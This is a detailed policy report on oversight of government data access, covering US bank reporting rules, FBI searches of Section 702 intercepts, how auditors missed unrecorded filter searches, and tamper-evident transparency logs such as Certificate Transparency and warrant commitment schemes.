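Banks can also protect themselves by dropping customers who might cause trouble. Repeated reports on an account often lead a bank to close it. Because staff cannot reveal the reports, the customer may never learn why or get a chance to correct a mistake. GAO estimated in 2018 that about 80 per cent of banks near the Mexican border had recently closed accounts because of money-laundering risks.

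Whole industries can lose access to banking this way. In 2013 Barclays decided to close the account of Dahabshiil, a company that many Somalis abroad used to send money to their families. Somalia had almost no functioning banks, so the families had few alternatives. Dahabshiil won a temporary court order that kept the account open, and the two companies later settled.

Congress outlawed structuring to stop drug traffickers from evading bank reports. But a shopkeeper who splits deposits to avoid a report also commits this crime, even if the money was earned legally, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) used to seize money on that basis. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector for tax administration examined a sample of these cases and found that about nine in ten involved lawfully earned money. Congress restricted such seizures in 2019.

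In August 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to act against banks that close accounts for political or religious reasons. The order left suspicious activity reports secret, so customers still cannot find out whether one led their bank to close their account.

### The case for the reports

In GAO's survey, 91 per cent of responding agencies said cash reports were important to their work, and 47 per cent searched them as standard practice in every investigation or prosecution. Only 60 per cent of the agencies surveyed replied, and those that use the reports most may have been more likely to reply.

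The strongest argument for the archive as a whole is that nobody knows in advance which name will matter. A report that looks useless when it arrives can reveal a hidden bank account years later. The share of reports that agencies open is therefore a poor measure of the archive's value. A police fingerprint file is similarly useful even though most of its prints never match a crime scene.

The criminal investigation branch of the IRS says 11.7 per cent of the cases it opened in fiscal 2025 began with a report under the Act, and almost 89 per cent involved a main suspect who appeared in one (IRS). The second figure is weaker evidence that the reports are useful, because a database this large will contain many suspects whether or not it helped to catch them. Nearly all the cases that began with a report began with a suspicious activity report, and cash reports started only about 1 per cent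 of the branch's investigations.

Bank reports helped expose two prominent politicians, neither of whom was laundering money. In 2007 banks reported unusual transfers by Eliot Spitzer, the governor of New York. Investigators looking for corruption found that he was paying prostitutes, and he resigned the next year without facing charges. Dennis Hastert, a former speaker of the House of Representatives, withdrew large sums to buy a man's silence, splitting the money into withdrawals below $10,000 to avoid bank reports. He admitted this crime, known as structuring, in 2015, and the case revealed that he had sexually abused boys he had coached decades earlier. Hastert's exposure served the public well, but both cases show how much of a person's private life financial records can reveal.

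Supporters also argue that the rules deter criminals or force them to take risks. Officials told GAO that traffickers who avoid cash reports have to split their deposits, which often triggers a suspicious activity report. The effect is plausible but hard to measure. Judge and Kashyap think the present system is obviously better than no rules but falls far short of what is possible.

The evidence supports suspicious activity reports better than cash reports. In GAO's survey, 90 per cent of agencies said they could have used suspicious activity reports instead of cash reports, and 64 per cent said this would have been about as efficient. Terrorism was the main reason for the 2001 expansion, but it accounts for little of the recorded use. In fiscal 2025, the FBI linked the reports to 15 per cent of its active international terrorism investigations and 39 per cent of its complex financial crime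 investigations.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration extended the system in some places and reduced it in others. In March 2025 FinCEN ordered money transmitters and similar businesses in 30 ZIP codes near the Mexican border to report cash transactions above $200, instead of the usual $10,000. Several businesses sued, and judges in Texas and California blocked the order for them. FinCEN renewed the order in September but raised the threshold to $1,000. In January 2026 it used the same power to require reports on transfers abroad of $3,000 or more from two Minnesota counties, as part of a fraud inquiry.

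The largest reduction was in reporting on company ownership. A 2021 law required most small companies to tell FinCEN who really owned or controlled them, so that criminals could not hide behind anonymous firms. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States, which cut the number that had to report from about 32 million to about 12,000, all of them foreign. The exemption did not change what banks report about their customers.

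Other changes were smaller. FinCEN postponed rules for investment advisers from 2026 to 2028. In October 2025, FinCEN and the banking regulators told banks that a deposit close to $10,000 was not in itself a reason to file a suspicious activity report, and that they did not have to document every decision not to file. This guidance directly addresses defensive reporting, though a bank may still prefer filing to relying on it.

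The threshold for cash reports was still $10,000 in FinCEN's review of May 2026, but bills in Congress would raise it to $30,000. GAO argued in *Money Laundering* (1994) that the volume of cash reports "can and should be reduced". It later calculated that a threshold of $20,000 would have removed 65 per cent of the reports filed in 2023, but an estimated 76 per cent of law enforcement agencies thought an increase would hurt their work.

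The European Union is still expanding its system. Its new Anti-Money Laundering Authority began work in Frankfurt in July 2025 and will directly supervise about 40 of the riskiest financial institutions from 2028. Common rules will apply from July 2027 and will later extend to professional football clubs. A single supervisor may make enforcement more consistent, but it could also give institutions more reason to report defensively.

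None of these changes reversed the growth in bank reporting. More cash reports and more suspicious activity reports were filed in fiscal 2025 than in any of the previous three years.

### Searching without collecting everything

Section 314(a) of the US PATRIOT Act already allows a narrower kind of search. An agency with credible evidence against someone can ask FinCEN to send the name to financial institutions, which check their records and reply only if they find a match. In fiscal 2025, agencies made 1,065 requests about 6,883 people or businesses, and nearly 14,000 institutions returned 64,259 matches. The government learns nothing about other customers, but thousands of institutions learn whom it suspects. Private set intersection could prevent this.

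Finding unknown launderers is harder, because they spread money across several banks and each bank sees only part of the pattern. In Project Aurora (2023), the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, tested ways for banks to analyse payments jointly without showing one another their customers' data. The joint methods detected up to three times as many laundering schemes as banks working alone, and cut false positives by up to 80 per cent. However, the test used artificial payments, and its simulated launderers may have been easier to catch than real ones.

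Swift, the network that carries messages between banks, reported a similar trial with 13 institutions in 2025. The institutions used federated learning, in which each bank trains a shared model on its own records and sends out only its adjustments to the model. The shared model was twice as good at spotting known frauds as a model trained at one bank, but the test again used artificial transactions.

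Five Dutch banks went further and analysed real payments. From 2020 their joint company, Transaction Monitoring Netherlands, combined records of business customers' payments after replacing names with codes. The Dutch privacy regulator warned that extending this to all customers would amount to mass surveillance. The banks began winding the project down in 2024, after new EU rules further restricted joint monitoring. Replacing names with codes protects customers much less than the cryptography in Project Aurora, because a distinctive pattern of payments can identify a customer without a name.

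## Searches of intercepted messages under Section 702

American agencies can search bank reports without a court's approval, and each agency logs its own use of the data it copies. The phone calls and emails that US intelligence agencies intercept under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) are more sensitive. A court, two Justice Department offices, Congress and an independent board all check how officials use them. The people whose messages are stored almost never find out, so they cannot complain, and other officials do almost all of the checking.

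Congress passed Section 702 in 2008 to give a legal basis to parts of an earlier programme created under President George W. Bush. It lets intelligence agencies require American phone and internet companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. Each year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence send a court a certification describing the kinds of intelligence they want and the rules for choosing targets and for storing and searching what they collect. Analysts then choose individual targets without a judge's approval. They enter the phone numbers and email addresses of foreigners likely to have such intelligence and record a reason for each.

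The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) estimates in its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) that there were 349,823 targets in 2025, 30 per cent more than in 2023. The law forbids the agencies to target Americans. But if a target exchanges emails with someone in Chicago, the agencies collect both sides of the conversation.

The FBI may then search its part of the store for an American's name, phone number or email address. It receives messages only from targets relevant to its full national security investigations, about 3 per cent of all targets in 2025. A search must be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence. Since 2024 the FBI has not been allowed to search purely for evidence of a crime, except to prevent death or serious injury or to meet its duty to produce evidence in a court case.

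### The layers of control

| Overseer | What it does | Where its information comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (11 federal judges) | Approves the certifications and rules each year, and can limit or end the surveillance | Mainly the government's own reports |
| National Security Division of the Justice Department | Audits every recorded FBI search for an American within 180 days | FBI search records |
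| Justice Department inspector general | Investigates the FBI's practices and reports to Congress | FBI files and staff |
| Congressional committees | Receive reports of violations and write the law | Agency reports and court opinions |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) | Reviews surveillance programmes and recommends changes, but cannot order them | Classified files and agency briefings |

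The court sometimes refuses approval. In February 2025, it rejected a new certification for intelligence on drug trafficking because two agencies' rules did not spell out the law's stricter standard for information about Americans. It approved a corrected version in April.

### What the auditors found

The court's April 2022 opinion, which the government published a year later, revealed more than 278,000 improper FBI searches. The court called the violations "persistent and widespread", according to *FBI Section 702 query violations*. One analyst had searched for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, believing that foreigners were trying to influence it. Justice Department reviewers concluded that only eight of the search terms had a strong enough foreign connection to justify a search.

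AP's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) reports that other improper searches concerned the racial justice protests of 2020 and the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. A later opinion described searches for a US senator and for a state judge who had complained to the FBI about a police chief.

Justice Department reviewers found many of these violations and reported them to the court, so the layers did detect misuse on a large scale, but only after FBI staff had run the searches. The court reapproved the programme each year.

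### Why the number of searches fell

The FBI's searches for Americans have fallen by more than 99 per cent since the first published count.

| Year to the end of November | FBI search terms concerning Americans |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

A change in counting explains little of this. Nextgov's *FBI Ran Over 3 Million Searches on Americans' Electronic Data* (2022) gave the first figure for 2021 as just under 3,394,053, which counted every search. The FBI now counts each name or number once, however often its staff search for it. Applying the new method to 2021 lowers the figure by only 13 per cent, and the table uses the new method throughout. EPIC, a privacy group, points out that the new method also hides repeated searches for the same person.

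The 2021 figure was unusually high because of one investigation, in which analysts ran about 1.9 million searches for possible victims of foreign hackers attacking critical infrastructure, according to the Dayton Daily News. Excluding those searches, the total still fell by almost 90 per cent the next year, from about 1.1 million.

The most clearly technical cause was a change to the software's default setting. When an agent looked up a name, the FBI's systems used to search Section 702 data automatically, even if the case had nothing to do with foreign intelligence. In 2021 the FBI changed the systems so that users had to choose to include that data, and a 2024 law made the new default compulsory. It works even if an agent is careless or has forgotten the training.

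Software can block a search until one person has entered a reason and another has approved the search, but it cannot check whether the reason is true or whether the approver has read it. The 2024 law accepts approval from a supervisor or a lawyer. FBI leaders at first allowed only lawyers to approve searches, and compliance improved. The same law ordered the inspector general to examine the FBI's searches, which led to DOJ OIG's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025). After seeing a draft, the FBI told DOJ OIG that it had decided for now not to let non-lawyer supervisors approve some searches, but DOJ OIG noted that this remained an option. FBI managers could therefore weaken this control without a change in the law.

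Training and discipline depend entirely on management. Staff must now pass an annual course, and supervisors can face consequences for their employees' violations. ODNI also attributes the low recent figures to "individual caution," which could fade as people get used to the rules.

Nobody has published an estimate of how much each change contributed. The timing suggests that the new default and the other changes of 2021 were the main cause of the first big drop, and the 2024 law of the later one. PCLOB's 2026 report also credits advance approval with reducing violations. But the figures for 2024 and 2025 leave out some searches.

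### Searches that nobody counted

In August 2024 the Justice Department discovered that an FBI search tool had an "advanced filter" that let staff look for Americans without leaving a record of the search. Suppose an agent opens all the messages of a foreign target, which requires no special approval, and then filters them to show only those exchanged with a woman in Ohio. He sees the same messages as if he had searched for her name among that target's communications, but he doesn't have to give a reason or get approval, and the system doesn't count it as a search.

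The department told the court about the filter, then spent several months deciding whether using it counted as a search. According to Just Security, the FBI disabled the filter in early 2025. Just Security concludes that the published counts of searches for 2024 and 2025, and possibly earlier years, are incomplete.

The problem then recurred. On 17 March 2026 the court approved another year of surveillance in an opinion that remains secret. The New York Times reported that the court had objected to search filters because narrowing results to one American's messages amounted to a search for that person, and that it had ordered the government to rebuild them. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* reports that the Justice Department appealed. The Brennan Center, which campaigns for tighter limits on surveillance, says press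 reports indicate that the FBI had adopted a second filtering tool and that the National Security Agency (NSA) and the CIA used similar ones.

These filters also make the FBI's compliance rate less reliable. The inspector general found that 98.6 per cent of searches in the year to April 2025 followed the rules, but a search that nobody recorded cannot lower that percentage. If staff made 7,000 recorded searches at that rate and another 3,000 unrecorded ones through a filter without the required approval, the official rate would still be 98.6 per cent, but only 69 per cent of all searches would have followed the rules. The number of filter searches is not public.

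FBI director Kash Patel told Congress in 2026 that searches were "over 99 percent compliant" and that the bureau double-checked all of them, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* Even a careful audit of recorded searches would have missed searches made through the filters.

### Who audits the auditors

The court has no inspectors to send into the agencies and usually hears only from the government, though it can appoint outside experts to argue for privacy. The agencies must report every violation they identify, so the court's knowledge depends on what officials recognise as a violation. According to EPIC's *DOJ Report Highlights Disagreements Between FBI, DOJ on Key FISA Processes* (2022), the inspector general found in 2022 that FBI lawyers and the National Security Division often disagreed about basic definitions,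 and that poor communication between them substantially delayed reports to the court. The filter dispute was another disagreement about a definition. A tamper-evident log of every message an agent opened would have avoided it, because nobody would have had to decide first whether the agent was "searching".

The National Security Division is in the same department as the FBI and reports to the same attorney general. The inspector general is more independent, but the October 2025 review covered only about a year of searches, and the inspector general could not conclude that the problems were "entirely in the past". The inspector general also found that the FBI's internal auditing office was understaffed and that the bureau was merging it into another division.

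PCLOB is outside the Justice Department and can publish its views. In 2023, its three Democratic members formed the majority that recommended that the FBI get a court's approval before reading the results of most searches for Americans. In January 2025 the White House removed all three, leaving one Republican. The board has continued to publish reports, but without a quorum of three it lost the power to act formally, including by making recommendations. Its independence also looks weaker when a president can dismiss members who disagree with him.

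Members of Congress can read the court's secret opinions but cannot freely tell voters what is in them. Senator Ron Wyden, who sits on the Senate Intelligence Committee, warned colleagues in April 2026 that the court had found "major compliance problems". By law the government had until 13 September to publish the March opinion or a summary of its legal conclusions. It missed the deadline, and Wyden and another senator demanded an explanation in October. Adding overseers has not solved the recursive oversight problem, because most of them depend on the same records and on the Justice Department's willingness to report what is missing.

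### What each deadline changed

Section 702 has always had a sunset clause, so Congress has repeatedly had to decide whether to keep it.

| Deadline | What Congress did | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2012 | Renewed it for five years | Nothing of substance |
| End of 2017 | Extended it briefly, then renewed it in January 2018 until the end of 2023 | The agencies had to adopt search rules and record each search term for an American. The FBI needed a court order to read the results of some searches in criminal cases. |
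| End of 2023 | Extended it to April 2024, then renewed it for two years | The FBI needed approval for each search for an American and could rarely search purely for evidence of crime. The law also added drug trafficking to the permitted subjects and covered more kinds of company. |
| 20 April 2026 | Extended it to 30 April and then to 12 June, when it lapsed | No new limits by early December |

A deadline can force Congress to negotiate, but it does not guarantee a useful result. According to EPIC, the FBI never complied with the 2018 requirement for a court order. A deadline can also be an opportunity for function creep, as in 2024, when the renewal tightened the search rules but also widened the surveillance.

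In 2026 the negotiations to renew Section 702 failed over an appointment that had little to do with privacy. The House voted on 29 April for a three-year renewal, but the Senate refused to take it up. President Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a housing regulator with no known national security experience, as acting director of national intelligence. Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said the parties had been "on the cusp" of an extension until then (Grayer, Kim and DeChalus, *FISA*, 2026). The House rejected a short extension by 218 votes to 198, and the law lapsed the next day.

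Surveillance continued after Section 702 lapsed because existing court orders remain valid until they expire in March 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) reports that companies that refuse to comply risk fines of $250,000 a day. In November the new director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had caused no substantial fall in collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. Unless Congress acts before the orders expire, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target.

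Congress does not always restore a surveillance power that lapses, and it has not restored Section 215 of the PATRIOT Act. That section allowed the FBI to obtain a wide range of business records with a court order, and the NSA used it to collect records of most Americans' phone calls until Congress ended that practice in 2015. The NSA closed a smaller replacement programme in 2019. PCLOB found that the replacement had cost $100 million and had only twice produced information the FBI did not already have.

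Section 215 expired on 15 March 2020. The House and Senate passed different renewal bills that spring, but Trump threatened a veto and the House stopped pursuing renewal. The FBI could still use the broad power in investigations that had begun before the deadline. For new investigations, the law returned to an older version that covered only a few kinds of business, such as hotels and car rental firms. The agencies had already given up the best-known use of Section 215, so they had less reason to fight for it than they now have for Section 702.

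By mid-November 2026, legislators had not decided whether to add a renewal of Section 702 to the annual defence bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). More than two dozen advocacy groups objected that adding it there would prevent a proper debate on warrants.

### The argument over a warrant

The government says that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information collected under Section 702. Officials also credit the programme with helping to disrupt terrorist plots and to find Ayman al-Zawahiri, the al-Qaeda leader whom an American drone killed in 2022. Outsiders cannot check how much of this intelligence the agencies could have obtained in other ways. The examples are a good argument for intercepting foreigners' messages, but a much weaker one against requiring warrants for searches about Americans.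 The main proposals would require warrants only for those searches and would not restrict the interception itself.

Officials also object that the law does not require a warrant, because the government already holds the messages lawfully. CSIS's *Section 702* compares a search to the FBI reading a suspect's tax return, which needs no warrant if the government obtained the return legally. It notes that the surveillance court has accepted this reasoning four times.

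They also say warrants would be too slow. An agent following an early lead may not yet have the evidence a judge would require, and a victim of foreign hackers may have done nothing wrong. ODNI estimates that the FBI used 786 search terms in 2025 mainly to protect the person concerned. Requiring warrants could also create a heavy workload, since the court issued only 278 individual surveillance orders that year. But the workload would be much lighter than when the FBI used 119,383 search terms a year, and exempting emergencies and victims who consent would reduce it further.

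Supporters of a warrant requirement reply that the FBI would need a warrant to tap an American's phone, so it should also need one to search for that person's intercepted messages with foreigners. Some courts have partly agreed. A federal appeals court ruled in 2019 that searching the stored messages is a separate event under the Fourth Amendment. A judge in Brooklyn later found that warrantless searches for one US resident's messages had violated the amendment, though she allowed the evidence. Locke Step, in *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, adds that inspectors can check a sworn warrant application line by line. After the FBI wiretapped Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser, an inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the applications. Judges had approved them all, so a warrant does not prevent every abuse, but it leaves a record of what the FBI claimed.

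More than half of the FBI's search terms in 2025 concerned Americans who were targets or subjects of its investigations. The FBI may already have had evidence to show a judge in those cases, although being under investigation is not enough for a warrant. An amendment to require a warrant failed in the House in April 2024 on a tied vote of 212 to 212. Under the amendment, the FBI could still have searched for any foreigner abroad without a judge's approval.

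## Tamper-evident logs of who looked at the data

Most of the people who check the FBI's searches depend on records that the FBI itself keeps. An agency that keeps its own records could delete an embarrassing entry, or add a missing approval a month late, and a later auditor might never find out. A transparency log is a public record that the operator can only add to, and it lets anyone detect such edits.

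The best-known transparency logs record the certificates that prove a website's identity, a use unrelated to surveillance. Companies now issue tens of millions of these certificates a day.

### The break-in at DigiNotar

When a browser connects to a bank's website, it needs evidence that the site belongs to the bank. A company called a certificate authority provides this by signing a certificate stating that a particular encryption key belongs to the site's web address. Treitz notes that browsers trust hundreds of top-level authorities and that each is a single point of failure (*Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, 2026).

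In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google. Someone used the Google certificate to intercept Gmail traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all of them in Iran. DigiNotar noticed the intrusion in July but did not tell the public. The interception came to light in late August, when an Iranian user reported a warning from Chrome, which had a built-in list of authorities allowed to vouch for Google's sites. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it went bankrupt in September.

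Google had no way to look up which certificates DigiNotar had issued in its name. Its engineers therefore designed Certificate Transparency, which became a published standard in 2013. Authorities submit their certificates to public logs, and website owners, or monitoring firms they hire, search the logs for certificates they did not request. Chrome has required logging for all new certificates since 2018, and the other major browsers now support the system. Logging gives a website's real owner a chance to see a false certificate, but it does not stop an authority from issuing one.

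### How a Merkle tree works

The logs store certificates in a Merkle tree. To build a tree from eight certificates, the operator hashes each one, joins neighbouring hashes in pairs, and hashes each pair, repeating the last two steps until a single hash remains.

| Row of the tree | Hashes in the row |
|---|---|
| Top (the root) | 1–8 |
| Third | 1–4, 5–8 |
| Second | 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 |
| Bottom | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 |

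Changing one letter of certificate 3 would change hash 3, which would in turn change hashes 3–4, 1–4 and the root. The operator signs and publishes the root, and so commits to the exact contents of the whole log.

An inclusion proof shows that a certificate is in the log. To prove that certificate 3 is there, the operator supplies hashes 4, 1–2 and 5–8. The person checking computes hash 3 from the certificate, combines it with hash 4 to get hash 3–4, combines that with hash 1–2 to get hash 1–4, and combines that with hash 5–8 to get a root. If this root matches the published one, the certificate is in the log.

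A consistency proof shows that the log has only grown. Suppose someone saved the root when the log held six certificates. That root combined the hash covering certificates 1–4 with the hash covering 5–6. Now that the log holds eight, the operator supplies those two hashes and the one covering 7–8. The first two should reproduce the old root, and all three should produce the new one. If the operator had altered certificate 2 in the meantime, it could not feasibly find hashes that produce both roots.

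These proofs stay small because each row has half as many hashes as the row below, so doubling the log adds only one hash to a proof. A proof needs three hashes in a log of eight entries and 30 in a log of a billion, since 2<sup>30</sup> is about 1.07 billion. At 32 bytes per hash, an inclusion proof in the billion-entry log takes 960 bytes, whereas a list of all the entries' hashes would take 32 gigabytes.

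### How an operator could show two versions

A dishonest operator could keep two trees, showing a bank's monitoring firm one without the false certificate and the victim one that contains it. Both trees would grow correctly and so pass every consistency proof. The firm and the victim could detect the fraud only if they compared roots.

That comparison has to be made over a channel the operator does not control. *Fortress* (2026) describes this problem for messaging services, some of which use transparency logs to publish their users' encryption keys. If Alice and Bob compare what they have seen by sending messages through the server they are trying to check, its operator can alter the messages to hide any difference.

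Independent witnesses can prevent a log from showing conflicting versions to different people. Each witness stores the last root it signed and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. Suppose there are five witnesses and browsers accept only roots signed by at least three. Two conflicting versions would need six signatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both, which an honest witness never does. If browsers required four signatures, at least three witnesses would have to cheat, but the log would stop working whenever two were offline.

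*Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft from the IETF, the internet's standards body, would have each certificate authority keep its own log. A certificate would consist of an inclusion proof, the authority's signature and signatures from outside parties that verify the log.

Today's browsers don't make every check that the mathematics allows. When an authority submits a certificate, the log's operator returns a signed promise to add it, usually within 24 hours. Browsers require two or three of these promises, but none of the browsers Treitz examined asks for an inclusion proof, which would show that the certificate is in the log. One reason is that the request would tell the log's operator which site the user was visiting. Chrome instead collects a sample of the promises from users who have opted in, and Google checks that the logs contain the certificates.

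Treitz used automated proof software to test whether Certificate Transparency always identifies the culprit when someone accepts a false certificate. The basic system does so only if the log's operator is honest. Chrome's sampling method can remove that assumption, but it requires trusting Google with part of some users' browsing history.

### Symantec and the cost of being caught

In September 2015, Google's staff found a logged certificate for google.com that Google had never requested. Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, had issued it during a test. Symantec dismissed the employees responsible and reported 23 improper test certificates. Google found more after a few minutes of searching the logs, and Symantec eventually acknowledged over 2,600.

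Google then required Symantec to log every new certificate. In January 2017 an independent researcher, Andrew Ayer, found more improperly issued certificates in the logs, and the investigation that followed found that Symantec had supervised its partners poorly. Google announced that Chrome would gradually stop trusting Symantec's certificates. Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, that year, and Chrome stopped trusting the last of the old certificates in October 2018.

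The logs supplied the evidence, but Symantec lost its business because browser makers could punish it without anyone's permission. Detection also depends on someone reading the logs. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian authority, issued 12 unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of an internet directory service run by the American company Cloudflare. Anyone could have found them in the public logs, but Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025. It admitted that its monitoring had failed, and said it had no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates.

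### Putting secret warrants on a public log

Certificates are public anyway, but publishing a surveillance order would warn the suspect. A court can publish a commitment, which fixes the contents of the order without revealing them. The court adds a long random number to the order and publishes only the hash of the combined text. Years later it can release the order and the random number, and anyone can check that they produce the published hash. If the court hashed the order alone, a suspect could guess the wording and check whether the hash matched, as with hashed phone numbers.

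Joshua Kroll, Edward Felten and Dan Boneh applied this idea to phone records in 2014, when the White House was planning to leave the records with phone companies and make the NSA seek a court's permission to see them. Princeton CITP's *Secure protocols for accountable warrant execution*, a summary by Felten, describes three parties: a company that holds records, an investigator who wants one, and a court. The court publishes a sealed version of every order. The investigator can read a record only if the court has issued a valid order for it and published the sealed version.

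The public can see that the court has sealed an order. After the court opens the order, the public can also see which record it covered. The company need not learn which record the investigator read, so its staff cannot warn the customer. Felten reports that the prototype was "reasonably fast even for data sets of national scope", but he gives no timings in his summary.

The court could still approve an unjustified search, though it could not later deny doing so or substitute a different order. The protocol also works with a much weaker authority than a judge. In one of Felten's examples, a senior FBI official authorises an FBI agent's request, so the log would reliably record approvals that involved very little independent scrutiny.

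### Commitments from judges, police and companies

*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) presents a fuller system for court orders that make technology companies hand over customers' data. In 2016 Google alone received 27,850 requests from American law enforcement, affecting 57,392 accounts. Courts often seal such orders and forbid the company to tell the customer. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, complained that courts often forget to unseal them, so temporary secrecy becomes permanent. He proposed a public cover sheet for every sealed order, and Frankle and colleagues developed this idea into a public log.

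| Who publishes | What they publish | What the public can check |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | A commitment to the order, and the date when the seal expires | That an order exists, when the court should open it, and that the opened order is the original |
| Police or other agency | A commitment to its request for data, with a zero-knowledge proof | That the request matches a judge's order |
| Company | A commitment to the data it supplied, with a zero-knowledge proof | That the data match the order and the request |
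| Courts together | National totals, such as the number of orders sent to Google | How much surveillance the courts approve |

An agency's proof normally reveals which order it relied on. In a district with little crime, that could alert a gang that a local judge had just approved surveillance. The agency can instead prove that its request matches one of the last 1,000 orders without revealing which one. Judges can also sign on behalf of a whole region.

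The totals come from secure multiparty computation. Each judge splits a figure into 12 secret shares and sends one to each of 12 regional appeals courts, which calculate the national total together. The arithmetic is reliable, but the total is accurate only if judges enter accurate figures, which Frankle and colleagues assume they do.

They tested the calculations on one computer with random data. Adding figures from 1,000 judges, slightly more than the federal courts have, took less than 20 seconds. Counting how many judges had exceeded a limit, such as ten orders to Google, was much slower and took tens of minutes in the larger tests. Each proof took a few seconds to a couple of minutes to create and was 287 bytes long. Checking one took a few milliseconds, or about a third of a second if the proof hid the order among 1,000 others. These delays hardly matter in a process that already takes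 hours or days.

Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that no technology can force a log to match events in the real world. If an agency sends a company a request that differs from the agency's log entry, the company can report it, and the agency can report a company that logs false information. But if the two collude, neither has to log anything. Frankle and colleagues would then rely on a judge to notice the missing entries when prosecutors use the data in court.

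That last safeguard is weakest for intelligence work, which seldom leads to a trial. Frankle and colleagues still propose using their system for the court that oversees Section 702. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (Goldwasser and Park, 2017) had already proposed a related method for that court, where even the legal rules may be secret.

### Why the courts still use paper

MIT CSAIL (2018) quoted Smith's hope that court administrators would adopt Frankle and colleagues' system once the "proof of concept becomes reality". Federal courts have not adopted it as ordinary procedure. Ukani, Greer and colleagues (2026) found in *WarrInt* that American warrants still have no built-in protection against forgery. In September 2023 Verizon accepted a fake search warrant and gave a woman's address to her stalker. Online sellers ask $100 to $250 to obtain data by impersonating police.

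A public log like the one Frankle and colleagues designed would make this fraud much harder, because a forged order would not match any judge's commitment. But Ukani and colleagues, who interviewed judges, clerks, agents and company staff, describe a court system that could not easily supply those commitments. Each of the 94 federal districts sets its own procedures. Clerks add case numbers and stamps after the judge has signed, which would change the document's hash. Many districts now require sealed documents to be filed on paper because they worry that the electronic filing system is not secure. Companies also cannot check a sealed order by phoning the court, because clerks are not allowed to confirm that it exists.

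Ukani and colleagues therefore built a more modest system that lets a document carry evidence of its authenticity through printing, faxing and scanning. It detected every forgery in their tests. It does not give the public a record of surveillance, and it cannot detect an agent who obtains a genuine warrant by lying to the judge. A public log could not detect this either, because it would record the commitment to that warrant as it would any other.

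### Estonia's access records

Estonia's government databases exchange information through X-Road, a system introduced in 2001 that signs and logs requests. The data tracker on a state website shows residents which institutions have used their data, and the national health portal shows patients who has opened their medical records.

Estonia also uses hash trees to protect some state records. Guardtime, an Estonian company, supplies the technology and has printed root hashes in newspapers, including the Financial Times. Newspapers provide good evidence of the original hashes because nobody can change every printed copy.

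Access records have helped to expose misuse. Estonia's data protection authority has fined police officers and health workers for looking people up without a work reason, which is similar to the NSA's LoveInt cases. It is less clear how many of the Estonian cases began with a citizen checking the website and how many with an agency's own audit.

The tracker covers only databases that have joined it, and an entry may name an institution without naming the official. Police and security agencies can hide some searches to protect investigations, and these might be the searches that worry people most.

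A log entry can also misidentify who made the request. In 2021 a man in Tallinn downloaded more than 286,000 identity photographs from a government database by exploiting a flaw that let him pose as the people pictured. The authorities noticed because of the unusual number of requests. A person who checked only the entry for their own photograph might have seen nothing strange.

An accurate log entry does not make a search lawful. In 2025 Estonia's chancellor of justice, Ülle Madise, who reviews whether officials respect constitutional rights, said that agencies had been obtaining bank account data without a proper legal basis, through a register originally intended for debt enforcement. A perfect log would have recorded those requests correctly, but someone would still have had to object to them.

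### Making the log part of the lock

A Merkle tree can show that nobody has altered the log's entries, but an official who reads the data by another route leaves no entry. FBI staff did this when they used filters that the bureau did not count as searches. Designers can close some of these routes by making it impossible to read the data without first adding an entry.

*Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)* (2023) describes a method called transparent decryption. People encrypt their data, and several automated trustees each hold a share of the key. To read any of the data, an investigator must first add a request to a log. Each trustee checks an inclusion proof for the request and a consistency proof for the log before it helps to decrypt the data. People can then check the log to see whether anyone has opened their data. Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer's design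 for police access to encrypted messages uses the same principle but hides the suspect's identity.

This protects the data only while they stay encrypted. Once an investigator has a readable copy, the log does not record who reads that copy later. If enough trustees conspired, they could also decrypt data without creating a log entry.

The designers also have to define what counts as reading. *Auditing without Leaks Despite Curiosity* (2025) uses a stricter definition than the FBI did. A read counts as soon as the requesting program has enough information to recover the data, even if it never formally completes the request. The paper's method combines access and logging so that every such read leaves a record.

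Small engineering choices can create gaps in a log. *Policy-Compliant Cloud Storage Systems* (2026) describes storage that gives regulators an encrypted record of who used personal data and checks that record for tampering. The system briefly pauses logging while a regulator retrieves the record, so that the entries don't change during the inspection. Unless it also pauses access to the data, some uses would go unrecorded.

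Detailed logs can endanger privacy, because a complete record of whom the police looked up is a list of suspects. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) discusses a Chinese identity system for AI agents, programs that act on a person's behalf, in which two agencies must cooperate to find out who is behind an agent. One can log which agent's reference number it handed over, and the other can log which number it matched to a person, but no overseer can currently combine the logs to audit a complete search. The paper suggests giving an oversight body the power to demand both logs, under its own legal constraints. That body could then identify the people behind the agents, so someone would have to log its searches too.

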